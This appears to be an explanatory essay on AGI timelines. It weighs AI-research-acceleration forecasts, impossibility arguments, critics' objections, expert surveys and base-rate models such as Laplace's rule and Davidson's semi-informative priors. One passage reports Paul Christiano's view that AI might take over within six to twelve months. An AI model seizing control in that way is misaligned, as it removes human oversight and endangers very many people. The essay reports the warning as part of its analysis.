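The first and third methods leave out further speedup from automation, so their dates could be too late. The labor method also leaves this out, but the self-reports it uses may be exaggerated, which would make its date too early. For uplift per index point, the date depends on the starting point. The group gets December if it accepts the staff reports and July if it assumes that AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier, because the whole effect would then have appeared in 12 months. Davidson's model assumes that r is high enough for the loop to accelerate, which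 is the point most in doubt.

The last method uses the AI Futures Model, which runs many simulated futures, each with different values for its uncertain parameters. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI's contribution matched 1.7x in November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a contribution of 1.2x in May, the median date became later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in the remaining runs.

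Filtering can be a sensible way to learn from a surprise, but here it relies on a small and unusual part of the original forecast. If METR's estimate is too high, the filter selects the wrong futures. Even if the estimate is right, the model may have failed to predict it because of a fault that filtering cannot correct. Lifland and colleagues looked for such faults and reached no firm conclusion. They wrote the update quickly and warned that it might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

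The six methods mostly agree, but that doesn't settle the matter, because several of them rely on data from Anthropic, including its index, staff reports and ratings. An error in that data could make several of the dates too early.

In a later post, the blogger thezvi thought the move toward earlier dates was reasonable but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

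In November, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, said, speaking for himself, that he saw a reasonable chance that within six months an AI disaster would kill very large numbers of people or a government would be overthrown. According to thezvi, Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, thinks AI might take over within six to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security improve. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, said that a naive reading of some evidence implied extreme superintelligence within a year, but she called for far more and better evidence. Mother Jones describes Christiano's six-month warning as an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

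### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI publishes more detail than Anthropic about how AI performs on the company's own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents complete tasks without human help.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varies with the kind of work. Agents succeed at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but only 35 percent of those that involve launching one and 25 percent of those that involve writing code to run finished models. OpenAI concludes that people remain central to AI development.

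These figures are far below what automated research would require, but they are rising quickly. In October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than in March on tasks half as long. By this measure, the length of task that agents could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. If a team with 60 percent of its people and the agents is worth as much as a full team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is much less than the 12x in Anthropic's polls, but the two companies asked different questions about different tools, and answers about hypothetical trades are weak evidence.

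Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more skeptical, based on similar data. He estimates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Time horizons projected from capability scores are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied.

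The 80 percent horizon can stay short while agents improve on longer work, because the standard is strict and some failures on short tasks may come from missing context that more capability would not supply. However, a researcher who must check every result because one in five is wrong saves much less time than the agent's speed suggests. Naam's evidence is therefore stronger against full automation in 2027 than against a substantial speedup from AI under human supervision.

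The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is also in dispute. Naam attributes much of it to the company catching up with the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but leave open how much came from AI. METR's finding about compute rules out only faster growth in training compute, so more staff, data or compute for experiments could still have contributed.

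### Human-level AI without the loop

The case for human-level AI by 2100 does not require this acceleration. At 15x growth a year, effective compute would reach the middle of Cotra's estimates in 4.6 years with no extra help from AI. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency grew 9x a year instead of 3x, effective compute would get there in 3.3 years, little more than a year sooner.

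AI's help with its own development matters more if compute growth slows, because AI systems that do research could then make up for a shortage of chips or people. But even if compute grew only 1.5x a year and algorithms stopped improving, the wait would be about 31 years.

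## Are there reasons to think it cannot be done, or not with present methods?

All the projections so far assume that nothing permanently prevents AI from reaching the human level. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists reject this assumption because they think a computer cannot in principle do what a mind does. Many AI researchers have a narrower doubt about whether present methods can reach human-level AI.

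### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic can prove every true statement about numbers. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that minds therefore cannot be machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books from 1989 onward.

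*Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2025) sets out a version of the argument that uses statements of the form "this mechanical check succeeds for every whole number." One example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a machine M can prove every such statement that an ideal mathematician can.

1. Gödel's method produces a statement G that M cannot prove, but that is true as long as M never proves a falsehood.
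2. The mathematician understands this and trusts M, so she accepts G.
3. She now knows something that M cannot prove, so M did not capture her ability after all.
4. M could have been any machine, so no machine captures her ability.

The mathematics in step 1 is sound, so the dispute is about the trust in step 2. Real mathematicians make mistakes, and a program that reproduced a mathematician would make them too. It would also be far too complicated for anyone to see that it was consistent. Without knowing that M is consistent, the mathematician can conclude only that *if* it is, G is true, and M can prove this conditional statement too. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley pointed out in 1962 that people face a similar limit. Lucas cannot consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", though everyone else can see that it is true.

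Even if Penrose's argument worked, it would show only that no program can have certain mathematical insights. Hacking, persuasion and engineering do not seem to depend on such insights. Penrose also treats the mind as physical. According to the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Penrose allows that thought may be a kind of computation that ordinary computers cannot perform. In that case, engineers might one day build a different machine that used the same physics.

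### Systems too complex to model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, argue that computers can never have human intelligence because they can run only mathematical models. They describe intelligence as an ability of a complex system, the human brain and body, which constantly takes in energy, changes its own structure and reacts differently depending on its history. They argue that no equations predict such a system with any accuracy, although mathematics can predict the orbits of planets.

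It may well be true that nobody will ever have an exact model of a brain. But this rules out human-level AI only if a machine must model the brain to match its abilities, and that assumption is weak. A climate model cannot predict whether it will rain on a given street in three months, but it still simulates rain realistically. AlphaGo beat the best human Go players without any model of how their brains work.

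In a 2019 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argued that computers cannot pass the Turing test, in which a judge talks to a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute chats picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. These chats were much shorter than the open-ended conversation Landgrebe and Smith had in mind, but even this result is surprising if their argument is right.

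### The intractability theorem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, claims to prove that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A computer could solve an intractable problem in principle, but the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no real computer could finish.

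They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behavior and any machine-learning method, including ones not yet invented. Each example pairs a situation *s* with what a person did in it. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves appropriately slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε

Here B is the set of all possible behaviors, and Bₛ is the set of those appropriate in situation *s*. The fraction is the success rate of choosing at random, and ε is a small margin. She needs to achieve this only with modest probability. This standard is extremely low, so a proof that even meeting it is intractable would be a powerful result.

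The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer receives strings of data, each labeled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the computer must decide which. This problem is NP-hard, so if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no fast method solves it in every case. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that worked on any data, she could solve Perfect-vs-Chance by running it on the labeled strings and checking whether the resulting program beat guessing. So no such learning method exists if the conjecture is true.

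In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Guerzhoy traces the error to the words "any data". The proof allows the data to follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including patterns designed to be unlearnable. Human behavior is much more structured. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and photographs contain objects with edges and parts. The theorem shows that every learning method fails on some data, which computer scientists already knew, but not that they all fail on human behavior.

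Guerzhoy tests the proof by substituting another task. If Dr. Ingenia had to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, every step would still apply, because no step depends on where the data came from. But neural networks learned to label those photographs well in 2012. The same reasoning also implies that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable.

Defenders could reply that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, so some human behavior is unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. If they use pen and paper, their notes become part of the data and may make learning easier. If someone encrypts a message with a secret key, no learner could predict the result without the key, but we can infer little about intelligence from that.

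A conference report in Neerlandistiek (2024) describes the theorem more cautiously, as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Practical methods do make such assumptions. For instance, the networks that succeeded on ImageNet were built on the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that human-like AI is not learnable. The theorem also covers only learning from examples of human behavior, while reinforcement learning can reward results that no person has produced.

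### The brain as a counterexample

Evolution, a physical process without a designer, produced the human brain. This counts against every argument that human-level AI is impossible in principle. Engineers may be able to find another physical process that produces human-level intelligence.

Guerzhoy applies this to claims of intractability. If no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language, then its appearance on Earth means that either the conjecture behind such proofs is false or an exponentially unlikely event happened here. Even if evolution was lucky, engineers could still study and copy the result. Luck also doesn't explain how billions of children each learn language in a few years, from far less text than a language model needs. Children do have a head start, because evolution has already shaped their brains.

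Someone who believes that thought is more than a physical process can reject this argument, but would have to explain why planning, writing software and proving theorems require the nonphysical part even though machines already do some of each.

The brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible, but not that we are close to building it. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped their connections. Yet Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, report that after a decade of work on the OpenWorm project, the simulated worm could neither crawl nor eat. Copying a human brain directly therefore looks very distant, so any human-level AI in the next few decades will probably have a different design.

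### LeCun and world models

Many critics say that language models can never do some particular thing. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of these arguments are really about whether the models can learn to do it from a feasible amount of data. One example is the argument made by Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist.

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun argued that intelligent behavior requires a world model, which an animal or machine uses to predict the results of its actions before taking them. He thinks language models lack one. His proposed alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, learns from video and other observations. It predicts an abstract summary of what it will observe next, so it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the motion of each leaf on a tree.

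A large enough neural network could represent a world model, so the open question is whether training produces one. In a January 2022 interview, LeCun said that even a vastly larger successor to GPT-3 would never learn from text that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it, because nobody writes this down. Little more than a year later, GPT-4 could answer questions about such situations.

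LeCun also argued that long answers must go wrong. If each token has a probability *e* of being a fatal error, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If the chance of an error at each token, *e*, is 0.1 percent, the formula gives a 37 percent chance that a 1,000-token answer is correct, and less than 0.01 percent for a 10,000-token answer. Reasoning models now write answers longer than 10,000 tokens, and they often do better when they write more. The formula assumes that a model can never recover from an error, but these models often notice their mistakes and go back.

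His point about the physical world has held up much better. He observed that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. No machine learns nearly that quickly, and robots still lag far behind software agents. Even so, LeCun thinks human-level AI could arrive this century. Sarma and colleagues quote him as saying in 2024 that it "will take several years if not a decade", though he added that it could take much longer.

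### Marcus and reliability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022) that larger networks would remain unreliable. He wanted to combine them with symbolic methods, in which a program follows explicit rules. If the title was a forecast of slower progress, it was wrong, because METR's estimates of the time horizon rose from a few minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours for the best models of early 2026. But Marcus deserves some credit for the idea of combining methods, since today's models do much of their best work by running code and using proof checkers.

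In 2022 he also offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet against AGI by 2029 and listed five tasks that he expected AI to fail. Whether AI can do them is now easier to judge for some tasks than for others.

- **Mathematics:** Marcus doubted that AI could translate arbitrary published proofs into a form that software can check. AI probably does most of this already. OpenAI published many machine-written results with Lean proofs in October 2026. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have since proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Even if that claim fails, the volume of formal proofs is far beyond what Marcus expected.
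- **Programming:** AI was to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description, and to do so reliably. AI can write that much, but reliability is still the difficulty. OpenAI's agents finish only about a third of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help.
- **Cooking:** AI was to work as a competent cook in any kitchen. Nobody has demonstrated this.

Experiments also supported the complaint about reliability. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added one irrelevant sentence to each problem in a set of school mathematics problems, and the tested models' scores fell by up to 65 percent. Better models have reduced concern about this particular failure, but not the general worry that models fail when a problem differs from those they trained on. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching models whose training costs more than $10 billion. The case that present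 methods are enough becomes much stronger if such models can handle new kinds of problems, cause and effect, and long chains of steps, and weaker if they stay brittle despite the extra computing.

### Learning quickly, and remembering it

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measuring intelligence by skill alone. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. If two equally prepared students reach the same level at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 100,000, the first is more intelligent by this standard.

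Chollet designed a set of puzzles, ARC, to test this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. He doubted that larger language models would solve them by recalling learned patterns. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored up to 88 percent, and models have since made fast progress on harder versions. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks as earlier models could not. Its success came from reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so it weakened his doubt about the wider family of methods more than his doubt about simply making models larger.

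His point about efficiency also still holds. GPT-3's training data came to roughly 300 billion tokens, or 100 lifetimes' worth of reading. By the same measure, the largest known datasets of 2024 held about 5,000 lifetimes' worth. Models have become more capable partly by training on much more text than any person could read.

Most models also stop learning when training ends. A model can use information in the current conversation or read notes it saved earlier, but its parameters stay the same. An employee who spends a year in a job improves in many ways she could not write down, while a model in the same job starts each session with only its notes. Developers can train a model further on new experience, but this often damages skills it already has.

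It is hard to know how serious this limit is. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025. He had named the lack of lasting learning as one of their faults. Two months later he described them as powerful tools that were upending his profession, although they still had this fault. Agents can evidently be very useful without lasting learning, but replacing an experienced employee may still require it or a good substitute, such as much longer memory or frequent retraining.

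### What researchers think of present methods

In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reported on a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Reasoning models had been available for only about six months, so "current approaches" may have meant something narrower to the respondents than it does today.

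In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers a similar question. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results.

| Opinion | Share |
|---|---|
| AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% |
| Present methods might be enough | 26.2% |
| Present methods are enough | 19.4% |
| AGI cannot be built | 3.9% (from a separate question) |

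The two surveys don't establish a trend, because they asked different people different questions. Doubt about present methods is still common, but almost nobody in the newer survey thought AGI impossible. Some respondents who thought a breakthrough was needed also seem to have expected AGI soon. Sixty-six percent said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 18 percent must have held that view and also thought a breakthrough was needed. Some of them may have contradicted themselves by saying both that AGI exists and that it still requires a breakthrough.

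Stanford University's AI100 project, which convenes a panel of experts every five years, published its third report on November 10, 2026. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford led the panel, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's 12 main conclusions, none of which is about whether present methods can reach AGI. The panel finds that scaling drove the chief advances of the last five years but is now running into limits on data and computing, so developers are turning to reasoning and to more computation when a model is run. It also calls the pace of those five years unprecedented and says that few people predicted it.

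### Seventy years to find other methods

Present methods don't have to be enough for human-level AI to be plausible before 2100. The field of AI took its name from a workshop in 1956, 70 years ago. Researchers first relied on hand-written logic, then on rules collected from human specialists, then on statistical learning, and since about 2012 mainly on deep neural networks. It would be surprising if the methods of 2026 were still dominant in 2100.

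A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability that present methods lead to human-level AI by 2100, and *q* the probability that other methods do so if present ones fail. The total is

p + (1 − p) × q

As an illustration, suppose someone gives present methods only a 10 percent chance of success, and gives their successors a 50 percent chance if present methods fail. The total is 55 percent. But the successors' chance depends partly on how present methods fail. If models stopped improving despite far more computing, that would suggest that the problem was harder than it had seemed, and investors might leave the field. Someone who lowered the successors' chance to 30 percent for these reasons would get a total of 37 percent.

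Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger version of the doubt, in which present systems fall short of AGI and also cannot invent the methods that would reach it. That would seriously weaken forecasts in which AI automates AI research by 2027 or 2028. But people could still find those methods themselves in the seven decades before 2100.

### Multiplying ten steps

The best-known numerical case against early AGI comes from Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI. They wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 at about 10 to 45 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten things that all had to happen for AGI to arrive by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. They then did the same for 2100.

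| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | Not needed |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
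| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| **All of them** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The usual reply to such calculations is that success at one step makes success at the others more likely. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, AI is fairly easy and each of ten steps has a 90 percent chance. In the other, it is hard and each has a 25 percent chance. The average chance per step is 57.5 percent. If the steps were independent, the chance of all ten succeeding would be 0.4 percent, the same as the 2043 estimate. But the correct answer is about 17 percent, nearly all of it from the easy world. Once several steps have succeeded, we are probably in the easy world, so each later step has a much higher chance than 57.5 percent.

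Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this, and say they raised their estimates for chips and power to reflect success at earlier steps. They also say that success would make some later steps harder, because governments might regulate AGI or go to war over it. Multiplying the conditional estimates is valid if they are right, but it is doubtful whether anyone can imagine nine successes vividly enough to estimate the tenth. For example, their 46 percent estimate for a massive expansion of chip production seems low if AI can already do almost any job for less than $25 an hour, because few investments would then pay better.

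The lowest estimate, 16 percent for cost, depends on a high estimate of the brain's computing rate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put this rate at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. An hour of computing that costs $9 at Carlsmith's rate would therefore cost at least $900,000. Present models do hours of skilled work for far less, which suggests that much of this work doesn't require so much computing. Raising the cost step to 80 percent would raise the total for 2043 to only 2 percent, because the total also depends on the other nine steps.

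The choice of target matters more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the probability of AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less and on a large scale. An AI as intelligent as a person that advised governments and wrote scientific papers, but was very expensive to run, would not count, though it could still be dangerous. Leaving out the steps for cost, robots and mass production, while keeping the other figures the same, raises the probability for 2043 from 0.4 percent to about 9 percent.

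Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves call their demanding kind of AGI "rather likely" by 2100. An AI invented in 2060 could learn at human speed and still be ready by then, and there would be decades to recover from a war or depression. Leaving out the same three steps raises their estimate for 2100 from 41 to about 61 percent.

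## What do base rates and past technology trends suggest?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base their estimate on a detailed picture of how people might develop AGI. Another approach is to ignore such details and look at how often comparable efforts have succeeded. That frequency is called a base rate, and the comparable cases are called the reference class. An insurer uses this approach when it prices a policy for a driver it knows only by age and address.

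The fact that nobody has built AGI yet does not mean the chance of building it is zero, because the same reasoning would have ruled out every invention before it first worked.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace faced the opposite problem when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the last N days. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is the same every day but unknown, and treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely before counting any sunrises. The probability of another sunrise is then (N + 1)/(N + 2).

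For AGI, each year of research is a trial that succeeds with an unknown probability *p*. If every value of *p* is equally likely at the start, the chance that the first *n* trials all fail is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over those values:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

To find the chance that the next *k* trials also fail, divide the chance of n + k failures by the chance of n failures:

(n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

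If each year since the field began in 1956 counts as one trial, 70 trials had failed by 2026 and 74 remain before 2100. The chance that all 74 fail is 71/145, or 49 percent, so the chance of AGI by 2100 is 51 percent. The chance by 2036 is 12 percent.

### A less generous starting point

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies Laplace's rule to AGI and then explains why the result is too high. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone isolated since 1956 who learns each year only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet.

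Under Laplace's rule, this person would have started with a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast, so the forecast starts far too high, and 70 failures don't bring it down enough. The forecast also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. If a trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success in the first decade is 83 percent, and if it lasts a month, 99 percent.

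Davidson replaced the 50 percent with a first-trial probability of 1/N, chosen to reflect how hard such projects usually are. In the simplest version of his model, the chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures is 1/(N + n), and the chance that the next *k* trials all fail is

(N + n − 1)/(N + n + k − 1)

Setting N = 2 gives Laplace's rule. With N = 300, the chance that AGI is not developed by 2100 is 369/443, which leaves a 17 percent chance of AGI by then.

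| First-trial probability | AGI within 100 years of 1956, as seen in 1956 | AGI between 2026 and 2036 | AGI between 2026 and 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 12% | 51% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 8% | 38% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 6% | 30% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 1% | 6% |

Seventy years of failure to build human-level AI should lower an estimate of the yearly chance of success much less if that estimate was already low. Under Laplace's rule, the chance starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/72. A starting chance of 1/300 falls only to 1/370, because someone who expected the work to take centuries should not be surprised that it has taken decades. A very low forecast for 2100 therefore has to come mainly from initial pessimism about the project.

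The starting date matters less for the same reason. Starting the count in 2000, roughly when a brain's worth of computing became affordable, raises Laplace's figure for 2100 from 51 to 73 percent, but raises the figure for 1/300 only from 17 to 19 percent. The count could arguably start in 5000 BC, since people have tried to automate their work since then, though a year in the Bronze Age saw far less technical progress than a year does now. When Davidson weighted years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the millennia before 1956 amounted to about 140 to 220 modern years.

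Forecasters can also differ over how confident to be in the first-trial probability. If that probability is 1/100, the formula above lowers the yearly chance to 1/150 after 50 failures. Someone less confident in the 1/100 figure might lower it to 1/200. That change alone cuts Davidson's result for 2100, counted from 2020, from 33 to 23 percent.

### Counting researchers and computing power

Counting by calendar years gives 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026, so Davidson tried counting research effort instead. In one version, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total years of work that researchers have put into AI. He chose the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same forecast as before. The number of AI papers had grown about 11 percent a year, so AI got roughly two and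 a half times as many trials a year as a typical field. This raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4 to 8 percent.

In another version, each 1 percent increase in the compute used for the largest training run counts as a trial. That raised the estimate for 2036 to 15 percent, partly because Davidson gave half the weight to versions that begin the count later. He then combined the three ways of counting, reserved some probability for AGI being impossible, and reduced the weight of versions in which AGI by 2020 had been most likely.

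| Davidson's assumptions | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 5% |
| Central | 8% | 20% |
| High | 18% | 35% |

Compute has since grown much faster than on his cautious path, so trials counted by compute are happening earlier than that path implied. On that path, the largest training run of 2036 would use about 2,200 times as much compute as GPT-3, but Grok 4 already used about 1,700 times as much in 2025. His aggressive path reaches 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2036, only about three times the size of the run that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030.

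### Where 1 in 300 comes from

Davidson took his first-trial probability from four reference classes. The last column of the table puts each of his figures into the formula above.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI between 2026 and 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) or 1/50 (optimistic) | 17% or 38% |
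| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 30% |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 27% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 24% |

He considered the first class the most relevant. He listed 11 major achievements of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years. But the list leaves out projects that failed, and AGI may be harder than most of the achievements on it, so he preferred the cautious figure. He thought figures as low as 1/3,000 were defensible, which would mean a 2 percent chance by 2100.

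The second class helps avoid predicting too many transformative technologies at once. If scientists were working on ten of them in 2020, a high first-trial probability for each would imply several breakthroughs every decade, which is faster than the usual pace. The third class has at most two members, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The data are best for mathematical conjectures, which the research group AI Impacts had studied, but Davidson doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He described all four arguments as fairly weak.

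A reader of the online summary *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same prior should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and a cure for aging. This is a fair test, and the model passes it. If ten such projects each had a 17 percent chance of succeeding by 2100, we should expect one or two to succeed, which is not an absurd result.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the model, raised the more basic objection that AI research had no clear "first trial", so it makes no sense to give that trial a probability, let alone to base the probabilities of all later trials on it. Davidson agrees that research is not really a series of independent attempts. He uses the trials to express a wide range of beliefs about how much effort AGI will take, and argues that the results depend mainly on his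 choice of inputs.

The model implies that AGI was more likely to arrive in 1957 than in any later year, which is plainly wrong. Davidson corrected this with a version in which AGI requires several separate achievements, such as human-level vision, language and planning. The yearly chance then starts near zero, rises for some decades and slowly declines. He kept the chance of success in the first century at 25 percent, and found that the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2 percent with one achievement to 5.4 percent with two and 6.9 percent with a hundred. Requiring more achievements can raise the estimate because the model assumes only that at least one is still missing, without specifying how many. Someone who thought that many were missing would give a lower estimate.

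### How far do exponential forecasts miss?

Most arguments for human-level AI this century extrapolate a trend, and the long record of other technologies can be used to test how well that works. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected the yearly costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and beer. From each point in the past, they projected costs forward using the average change over the preceding five years, then compared the projections with actual costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

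They measured costs in logarithms, so that a steady percentage fall forms a straight line. In the basic version of their model, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is approximately

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a year's random departure from the trend, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term grows because random shocks accumulate. The second grows faster because a small mistake about the rate of progress adds to the error every year. Shocks also tend to persist from one year to the next, which roughly doubled the squared errors. With a correction for this persistence, the formula matched the record well.

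The table uses the corrected formula to show how the errors build up for solar panels. Solar panel prices had fallen about 10 percent a year over 33 years, with K about 0.15. The range in the table covers about two-thirds of the outcomes.

| Years ahead | Forecast fall in price | Likely range | Chance of at least a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7-fold | 1.3- to 5.6-fold | 4% |
| 20 | 7.4-fold | 2.3- to 23-fold | 40% |
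| 70 | 1,100-fold | 53- to 23,000-fold | 94% |

At 70 years, a forecast of the price becomes almost useless, because the top of the range is more than 400 times the bottom. But a forecast that the price will fall at least tenfold becomes much more reliable, because the expected progress grows faster than the error. The claim about human-level AI by 2100 is like the tenfold forecast, because it requires only that progress pass a threshold in time. A ten-year forecast has much less margin for error.

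The 94 percent figure depends on the assumption that solar panels keep following the same process for 70 years, and the study offers little support for that. Few of its records were long enough to test forecasts beyond 20 years. When forecasts looked more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to fall somewhat short of them. Farmer and Lafond also cite research suggesting that a steady exponential may describe computers well only over periods of 50 years or less, because over longer periods computers improved at an increasing rate.

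The choice of technologies also favors trends that lasted. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. This test could exclude a technology whose costs fell for a while and then rose.

AI chips fit this history reasonably well. Their performance per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, a little slower than transistors and computer memory improved in the study. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, far faster than any technology in the sample improved. The fastest, DNA sequencing, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year. The faster trends were also more erratic.

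Forecasters sometimes use Wright's law instead, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on production and forecasts based on the passage of time nearly always missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. So if a forecast for AI based on how much companies build agrees with one based on the passage of time, that adds little confidence.

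### How often does technology jump ahead?

A trend forecast can also fail because progress suddenly jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for such jumps in 38 trends and measured them in years of progress at the old rate. For example, if a record had risen by two units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it would have made 100 years' progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

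Ten events produced a clear jump of more than a century's worth of progress. The largest, about 7,000 years, came when nuclear weapons increased explosive power per kilogram. Others included the first transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nonstop transatlantic flight, and the intercontinental missile. On average, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance per year of such a jump, or 1 percent over ten years and about 7 percent over the 74 years to 2100. The true rate for technology in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It found no jump of even ten years in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition when deep learning took over in 2012, though it had only two years of earlier data for image recognition.

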